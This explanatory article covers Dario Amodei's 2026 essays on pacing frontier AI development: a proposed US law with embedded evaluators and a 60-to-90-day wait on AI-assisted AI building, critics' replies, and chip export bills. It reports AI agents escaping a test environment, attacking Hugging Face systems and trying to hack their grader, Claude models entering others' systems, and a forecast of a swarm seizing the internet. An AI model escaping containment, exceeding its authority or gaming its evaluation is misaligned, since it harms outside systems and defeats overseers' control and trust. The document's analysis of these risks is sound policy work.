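# Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" and its proposals to slow AI development

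## The essay and the September call that preceded it

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In it he outlines a possible US law on the most capable AI models and reports what Anthropic has begun to do without one. He wants to slow the growth of AI capabilities, but not halt it, so that work on safety can keep up. He calls this pacing, and had made the general case for it in an essay in September.

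The outline of the law has five principles, and Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards following them:

- Risk assessment requirements, which Anthropic has long wanted for models on commercial release.
- Testing and auditing.
- Embedded evaluators: outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.
- A speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable.
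- Pacing the frontier as a whole, so that capabilities do not outgrow the safeguards.
- Anthropic's own steps: embedded evaluators already at work, a 14-day version of the wait, a delay of at least six weeks to the training of its next model, and pauses in the release of new ones.

Anthropic's 14 days fall far short of what its chief executive recommends to lawmakers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

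Amodei began his career as a biologist. He moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments, and by 2016 he was also working on its dangers. He later left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because, according to Lawfare, he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. He and his co-founders have run Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for six years. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that binds itself to a public purpose as well as to profit. Anthropic acknowledges that it is in a "peculiar position" because it builds AI while believing that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It defends this as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than developers who care less.

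Amodei expects this bet to pay off through what he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, good people join because of it, and he asks each new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise the practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts people. His larger complaint is that a company racing to the front to set an example also makes everyone else move faster, which he considers a poor trade because he thinks Anthropic's own safety standard is far too low.

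Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that the Race to the Top works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. But now that AI is overtaking people in one domain after another, he no longer thinks steering its development well is enough, and he believes the industry also has to slow down.

### How a frontier model comes about

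A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Its training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Further training then shapes how it behaves. The model's learning is stored as numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, even without the developer's permission, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model.

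Much of that shaping has to do with alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. The word also refers to research aimed at achieving this. Most of Amodei's worries concern models that are very capable but badly aligned. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model mainly to secure model weights and improve the quality of alignment.

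Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it. It matters here because the users include the researchers who are building the next model. A law that governed only public release would let them use a new model to help build its successor as soon as that new model was ready.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models, and it comes in degrees. At the low end, a programmer lets a model write routine code for the next training run. Further along, models design and run experiments while people decide which questions are worth asking. At the far end, models build their successors, which build theirs, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls only this last stage "full RSI", and his speed limit should prevent it.

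Press reports do not always distinguish between degrees of RSI. Lotz defines it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance, which is only the most advanced degree, while The Straits Times uses the term for the process in general. Amodei's statements in September and November can both be true because they concern different degrees. In September he wrote that RSI was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, but he was describing AI that helps researchers. In November he wrote about AI that replaces them, saying that models could not yet build their successors on their own, though they might become "capable of it in the near future".

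### The September essay

Amodei published the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12, 2026. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought the idea made little sense because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time, but two things changed his mind.

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the resulting systems.

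The other was an incident at OpenAI. Over the summer a swarm of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment and attacked external computer systems without being asked to. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 700 agents got into secure systems at Hugging Face, a company that provides infrastructure for AI developers. They also tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. Amodei compared them to a "fanatically devoted collective", whose members would sacrifice themselves for the success of the group.

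Nobody was harmed and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei warned against taking comfort from that. In his view, a more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage even if it were no worse aligned than this one. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The timeframe and the sum are his own judgement.

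Amodei's claim that the problem went beyond one company is better supported. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other people's systems without authorization. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

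His remedy was a plan in three steps, which the parties need not take strictly in order.

The plan starts with embedding outside evaluators in each frontier company. A team from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, would have ongoing access similar to that of employees. The team would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, and report incidents. It would also help assess alignment, both in finished models and in the training processes that produce them. Amodei compared this to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He considered it the key step for verification because someone must be able to check whether companies that promise to slow down do so. Anthropic committed to it immediately, without waiting for others, and Amodei called on governments to require the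 same of its competitors.

The next proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

In the last, global step, the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. In November Amodei restated this as coordinating with China on safety while continuing to limit technology exports.

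Competitors at first reacted warmly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would take in independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, also responded favourably. For a few days, the heads of three leading developers all publicly supported a slowdown.

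Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and particularly that Amodei should set the pace, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public at the time. This objection is more to Amodei than to his argument, and it doesn't affect whether progress is outrunning safety work. It does expose a weakness in the September plan, whose only firm commitment was one company's promise about its own conduct.

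### Between the two essays

Washington responded on September 29, when President Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as *AISN #83* explains (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Superintelligence" ordinarily means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt his term the same day.

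The companies agreed to four layers of control. As Mascellino describes them, a developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack into systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties for now and leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later make these measures binding.

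Trump called the document "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, which is nearly the opposite of what Amodei had asked for. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

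In his November essay, Amodei generously credits the accord with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluation, but the resemblance is loose. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, gives an outsider the access of an employee or limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The accord and the September plan do share the idea that someone other than the developer should check the developer's controls.

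Anthropic meanwhile carried out its own promise. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. That gives Amodei's first reason for pacing some outside support. But a doubling of speed is far short of full RSI, and is what one would expect if people still ran the research with very good tools.

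The midterm elections in early November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On November 19 Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq in a record-breaking debut. Its leaked prospectus had warned investors, as Basu noted, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After the listing, Anthropic had to answer to outside shareholders for any delay it imposed on itself. The shares dipped below their offer price of $83 within days. They rose by about 8% on the morning the second essay appeared, so the essay does not seem to have alarmed investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

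### What Part 2 adds

The two essays share a diagnosis but differ in how much they commit anyone to.

| Subject | Before November 30 | In Part 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | A long-standing request of Anthropic's | An element of a federal law |
| Testing and auditing | An aviation-style testing regime, which Anthropic proposed earlier in 2026 | An element of the same law |
| Embedded evaluators | A promise by Anthropic and a call on governments to bind the others | Work under way at Anthropic; a legal duty for every frontier company |
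| AI that builds better AI | Limits on "unchecked" progress, to be agreed among companies | A legal wait of 60 to 90 days; 14 days at Anthropic |
| Growth of capabilities in general | A common effort by companies in democracies, with government help | A principle of US law; a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run |
| Other countries | One of three steps | A brief restatement, and applause for a new US–China incident hotline |
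| Anthropic's own commitments | One | Several |

Anthropic had made some of these proposals before. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) records that the company had already published an Advanced AI Framework, together with another essay by Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. There it proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Anthropic had been asking for risk assessments for even longer. The new proposals are mostly in the lower half of the list of principles, where Amodei asks for the law to govern the speed of development as well as the safety of the resulting systems.

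The move from agreement to legislation also partly answers Karpf. The September call was for the companies to coordinate, with governments helping where the law stood in their way, but under the November proposal Congress would set rules that the companies must obey. Amodei calls his text an early outline, and in it he wants the federal rules to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Although he heads one of the companies that the law would bind, legislators could change his proposal, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with the company's promises.

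A general call to slow down is hard to dispute or test, but Part 2 gave critics specific numbers to assess. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that he had been too kind and that the speed in his metaphor should be more like 85. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a quantitative forecast to estimate how the wait would affect the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI). They compared the result with Amodei's September claim that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and concluded that the proposals in their current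 form would not gain that much time.

International coordination has a smaller role in the essay than in the September plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, notes that Amodei now mentions it only sparingly. Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the risks very small, but acknowledges that Amodei does not say so. Amodei may instead have focused on the United States because he was outlining a US bill, and Congress cannot legislate for China.

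## The argument for slowing down without stopping

In his September essay, Amodei defined pacing as building AI slowly enough to make it safe and fast enough to deliver its benefits. Companies would keep training models and making technical progress, but they would take the time to align and safeguard their models properly, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He expected progress to "still seem fast".

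In a pause, companies stop training more capable models for a limited time and then resume. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which made the idea famous, asked for a pause of at least six months. A halt has no planned end, though whoever calls for it may name a condition for resuming. A government enforces a ban by law. Amodei wants to avoid all three, although the distinction between pacing and pausing is less clear in practice. His waiting period stops one use of a new model, but researchers can keep working with older models and the company can use the new one for other purposes.

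Amodei's argument for slowing down without stopping is roughly that the danger of AI depends on how people build it, and that careful builders can make the danger very small. They need time to do this, and can use it to study today's models. He therefore thinks that another year or two would help a great deal, but that stopping altogether is neither possible nor wise. Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument.

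### Whether care can make the risk very small

Amodei has long thought that the probability of an AI disaster depends on the choices people make when building AI, and is not fixed, as people sometimes suggest. Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the company trains it, how well researchers can look inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei adds that well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. He accepts that the risks will never reach zero, but believes that the right choices can make them "very small".

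Mowshowitz agrees with much of this. He writes that safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social ones. But he objects that Amodei asserts the conclusion more than he argues for it. He calls Amodei's view "the operational excellence theory of alignment", meaning that if everyone does the job well and shows moderate caution, the risk falls to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy.

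This is a fair criticism. Amodei's examples are good evidence that carelessness makes AI more dangerous, but they don't show that care is enough to make it safe. A skilled surgeon improves the odds in any operation, but many patients don't survive certain operations even with the best surgeons. Aligning a superintelligence could be like one of those operations. To answer Mowshowitz, Amodei would need evidence that safety methods keep working as models become much more capable, and preferably an estimate of the risk that remains when a company does everything right.

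Even then, a careful company would mainly make its own models safer. Amodei stresses that a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and the least careful of them could still cause a disaster. So he also needs a way to spread good practices to other developers.

### The race to the top

Amodei's answer is the race to the top, which means showing by example that responsible practices are possible, then relying on "market-like forces" to get the other companies to follow. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

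The mechanism works partly through publication. When Anthropic publishes a technical safety method, competitors can adopt it, and when it publishes a detailed analysis of risks, the public can better oversee the industry. The mechanism also works like a market, through people whose favour every company wants. Amodei's main example is recruits who turn down other companies and tell them why, but he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. For instance, a bank might choose its AI supplier for its safety record, or a journalist might ask a company why it lacks a safeguard that its competitor has. Amodei compares these effects to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people who pursue their own interests bring about a common good that nobody planned. He argues that people underestimate these effects because nobody directs them.

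His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, but there has been one public test. Reece recorded Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which came on the same day as Anthropic's own promise. Even CA23 (2026), a mostly hostile critic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably led its competitors to improve their safety practices in ways they otherwise would not have. Still, embedded evaluators need not slow anyone's research. The evidence for the mechanism would be stronger if rivals copied a practice that delays them, such as the 14-day wait.

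Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that setting an example can do much without the threat of punishment. He responds to Amodei's comparison with banking by arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because a government backs them with serious penalties, a power METR doesn't have.

Amodei concedes that to stay in front, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, which accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore running a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He points to a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top also works when a company is behind, though not "quite as powerfully". If so, Anthropic could drop back to second place, or share first, and keep much of its influence.

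In his defence, Amodei cites Anthropic's record, writing that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, since Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. Amodei would have to show that leading improves the safety of other companies' models enough to outweigh the lost time. This is hard to measure, and a few sacrifices by Anthropic are not enough to show it.

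### What the extra time is for

Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to work on. Models then could not act coherently as agents in the world, and they were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong otherwise. The Hugging Face attack is an unpleasant example, since nobody in 2023 could have studied how hundreds of agents come to join an attack that no one asked for.

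The value of slowing down to study current models depends on whether the lessons carry over to far more capable systems. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, sums up a current argument about "prosaic" alignment, which is roughly alignment work on the kinds of models that companies build today. Sceptics think its techniques are unlikely to scale to superintelligence. They add that a company needs a reasonably aligned model before it can release one, so this research speeds companies up without making anyone safer. They also argue that it may prevent an alarming but limited accident that could spur humanity to pause. Defenders reply that researchers are learning a lot, and that people will at least be able to safely use models a generation or two ahead, which could then speed up further alignment research. Amodei's case for pacing depends on the defenders being right,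 because if the sceptics are right, time spent studying current models will yield little that matters later.

Lifland and his colleagues do not share Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two, because they do not think anyone is that close to knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps with the research as the companies plan. They think making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, which is longer than the US lead over China and so would probably require an international agreement.

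Some of this disagreement is about how far the risk must fall. Suppose, for illustration, that two more years cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. The risk would be greatly reduced but still higher than any airline passenger would accept. In September Amodei wrote of greatly reducing the risk, and in November of making the risks very small, which is a much stricter standard. Lifland holds him to the stricter one. To meet it, Amodei would have to name the research problems that must still be solved to make the risk very small, and give some reason to expect solutions in two years rather than ten. The proposals would also have to gain that much time, and Gould and Bostock doubt that they would.

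Amodei also thinks society must have a say in how people use AI, and public deliberation takes time. This is a good reason to want a delay even for someone who expects little from alignment research, though it doesn't determine how long the delay should be.

### Why Amodei would not stop

In November Amodei gave three reasons why stopping or pausing would be "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds that Amodei asserts the belief about safety without arguing for it. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. That promise is important, but he makes it in a ten-word parenthesis, and it would be more convincing if he named the findings that would change his mind.

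Amodei has personal reasons to care about AI's medical benefits. His father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people will die because of any delay, including the one he proposes. Slowing down for a year or two could postpone those cures by a year or two, and he evidently considers the added safety worth it. The benefits therefore don't rule out stopping in principle, but the longer a stop lasted, the more people would die waiting for cures.

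Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that people who worry about stopping AI too much have their priorities badly wrong. She considers the stakes of overregulation minuscule next to those of underregulation. She also doesn't expect a stop to last extremely long, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they never get warm again. Her argument is convincing about a permanent stop but less so about a twenty-year one, during which a great many lives would be lost if Amodei's expectations are right. Grace would presumably still prefer a stop of that length to the risks of underregulation.

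Amodei has some support on feasibility from within the industry. In August 2026 employees of frontier companies published an open letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wanted the world to have the option of buying time, but they wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and that the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier do not yet exist. The letter's support for Amodei is limited because his proposal needs those tools too. Slowing everyone down takes agreement and inspection, just as stopping everyone does. Slowing may even be harder to inspect, since an inspector can probably tell more easily whether a large training run is happening than whether a company is going slowly enough.

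Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then make a determined effort to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks development should resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing to superintelligence. Even then, it should go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States also looks for ways to slow China down. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is much weaker against this kind of pause, because the pause would end if China refused to make a deal. To argue against it, Amodei would have to show that even a short pause would do too much harm or that no worthwhile agreement is achievable.

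In Häggström's analogy, a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon can hardly see and doesn't know where the edge is, so driving slower only postpones the fall. Slowing down does help a driver who can see a little way ahead, because a slower car needs less road to stop. How well the analogy applies therefore depends on whether AI developers are as blind as Häggström's driver, and Amodei in effect claims they are not when he talks of a gold mine. To answer Häggström, he would have to show that companies would see signs of dangerous capabilities early enough to brake, and that they would then do so. The Hugging Face incident can support Amodei, because the warning came before any serious damage, or Häggström, because it came only after the agents had escaped from an environment meant to contain them.

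### The dispute over stopping alone

Häggström also has a moral objection. Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait that Amodei recommends unless it has a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

That places him on one side of a dispute that occupied much of November. It began when Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following among people who worry about AI, published a post called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes the three demands that Alexander attributes to SURA's supporters. The first is that a company that takes alignment seriously must stop, whether or not it expects the others to race on. The second is that its employees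 should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is morally better than its competitors. The third is that a country that takes alignment seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects countries such as China to continue.

Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that in a large share of the futures where things go well, people had to fall back on what he calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes that plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). Under this plan, the companies that care about alignment widen their lead as far as they can. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last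 possible moment before the less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, nobody will be able to do this.

Anthropic has similarly argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Yet Plan C is very nearly an attempt to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which Amodei says he is not trying to do. CA23 concludes from Anthropic's behaviour that this is its strategy anyway: race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, then gamble on the rest of the way to superintelligence. CA23 also expects that lead to be less than a month, which would make the pause at the end of Plan C very short.

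A believer in Plan C could object in turn that by waiting 14 days now, a company uses up lead it could have saved for the critical moment. Amodei would have to reply either that the other companies will slow down too, which is the purpose of his law, or that two weeks of safety work are worth more on today's models than on later ones. The second reply is awkward, because later models would presumably teach researchers more about the systems that worry him most.

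Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause may fail and that the world needs a fallback, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that calls to stop must damage that fallback. He says extreme calls could, but reasonable ones would probably help even the fallback, though he is unsure. In his view, people who quit a leading lab and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, and every advance in capabilities uses up time. He argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He does not know whether alignment is hopeless in a race or difficult but doable, and he thinks building superintelligence could go badly even if alignment is solved.

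Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds, with what he calls medium confidence. He compares it to an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that both rest on the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should get there first. He cites one of Alexander's own essays from the 2010s, which favored asymmetric weapons over symmetric ones. Asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right, while symmetric ones, such as violence, work equally well for anyone. Racing ahead is symmetric because every lab can believe that it is the responsible one, and if they all act on that belief, they create the race that everyone fears.

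The objection also applies to Amodei, to the extent that he wants democracies to stay ahead because he considers them more trustworthy with AI. His best answer is the proposed law, which would limit how fast Anthropic and its American rivals can develop AI. The case for such a limit does not depend on any of those companies being trustworthy. But he would still need to explain why people in other countries should trust an American lead.

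Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply that he had never proposed to skip the bargaining. Alexander wants a mutual pause first and, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He rejects pressing the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. War is evil, he writes, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender for that reason, nor would he ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers different comparisons. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would ruin every harvest on Earth and wipe out humanity. One country is secretly building up the means to threaten this and seize power, and another starts stockpiling so that it can do the same first. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second country for its plans, and clearly thinks that no one should.

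These comparisons differ in how dangerous the thing itself is. Ukraine can win its war without destroying the world, whereas Pace's arsenal would kill everyone no matter who fired it. Superintelligence resembles Ukraine's army if careful people can build it safely and Pace's arsenal if they can't. Amodei would therefore need to support his claim about very small risk before he could use Alexander's analogies.

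The demand that employees quit is easier to rebut than the demand that companies stop. Halberstadt points out that many talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. If a worried person turns down an alignment job, someone equally able and less worried will take it. Insiders also have more influence, and they can still resign later, ideally together with colleagues and over a red line they announced in advance. These arguments don't fully apply to companies. Only a handful can build frontier models, so if one stops, there is no supply of others ready to replace it.

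Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and it resumes training if others do not pause in response. The company can define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry. Irving concedes that a conditional pause would require the company to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence.

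A pause that ends if nobody follows is harder for Amodei to dismiss than an unconditional stop, because Anthropic's 14-day wait is already a small unilateral experiment. Anthropic would mainly lose some of its lead. If that lead is as short as CA23 expects, Anthropic could lose first place in a trial of even a month or two. But Amodei himself says that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind. He would have to show that the influence Anthropic lost by temporarily falling back would outweigh the chance that OpenAI or another rival would follow its example.

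## Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

If Congress makes US companies wait 60 to 90 days before their newest models can help build the next ones, developers in China, who aren't bound by US law, can keep working and close some of the gap. The wait would repeat after each new frontier model, so the losses would add up. If models are about to take over much of the work of building their successors, a few weeks could decide which country reaches that point first, and that country may gain a permanent lead. If Chinese developers took the lead and were less careful, the United States would have given up its advantage without making anyone safer.

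Amodei has to take this objection seriously because he shares its main premise, that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who sponsors one of the bills Amodei supports, says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) that the winner of the race "will determine the future of global military superiority". If Banks is right, even a small chance of losing the race is a serious drawback for a safety measure.

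Amodei replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. He adds that worries about China must be balanced against the need for safety. Amodei had claimed in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Mowshowitz thinks the reply is correct, but whether it is depends partly on the length of the delay. It could be correct for a delay of two months but not for one of two years.

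### How Chinese developers keep up

The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The gap may be larger than released models suggest, since companies can use a new model internally before releasing it. Still, a gap of months is surprisingly small given how far China trails in hardware. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) put Nvidia's leading AI chips at five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei, and said the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's latest chip still lagged behind one that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Huawei also makes few AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* cites reports of 750,000 this year, less than 1% of the output of US-designed chips after adjusting for quality.

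Chinese developers do better than this because they also use American chips. The Trump administration has allowed Nvidia, case by case, to sell them the H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell chips. Nvidia has now stopped those sales, but it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Smugglers are also bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on December 3.

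A Chinese company can also train a model on chips that never enter China, by renting time on them in a foreign data centre. A new US Commerce Department rule, which took effect on November 19, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese developers, expects that losing all such access would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). This is the most direct evidence that chip controls can slow Chinese developers, though it is one company's forecast about a complete cutoff, which the rule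 may not achieve.

Chinese developers may also be learning from American models through distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to imitate its answers. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

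The dispute is about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, the objection to pacing is somewhat weaker, because Chinese developers who depend on American models would slow down when those models improved more slowly. They could catch up with American companies through distillation but would struggle to overtake them.

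Distillation also creates a problem for the 60-to-90-day waiting period. If an American company releases a new model to the public during that period, a Chinese developer could use it to improve its own next model while the American company could not. Anthropic has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models since September 2025, but the agencies' accusations suggest that such bans are hard to enforce. The law could close this gap by delaying public release too, but that would cost the companies more.

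### The three chip bills

To slow China's AI development, Amodei asks for three bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Anthropic took a similar position before it called for pacing. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) said access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the bills because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

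The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier version set two years, according to *Tech* (2026), an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Exporters would need individual licences for less advanced AI chips. Before granting one, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply for American customers or help unauthorized users reach the chips remotely. Congress would then have 30 days to block the licence. The bill also has provisions against Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, but its central ban writes existing policy into law. That would stop this president or the next from relaxing the restrictions, but would not by itself make Chinese developers any slower than they are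 now.

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. It would require the Commerce Department to write rules allowing companies to export advanced AI chips only with some way to track the chips' location or monitor stocks of them. Companies would also have to alert the government when they detect that someone has diverted their chips, according to one of the bill's sponsors in a U.S. Congress hearing transcript (2025). The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reports in *Congress moves to tighten curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) that an industry group including Nvidia had objected that the tracking technology was untested and might not be feasible. That objection became harder to maintain on November 30, when Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits.

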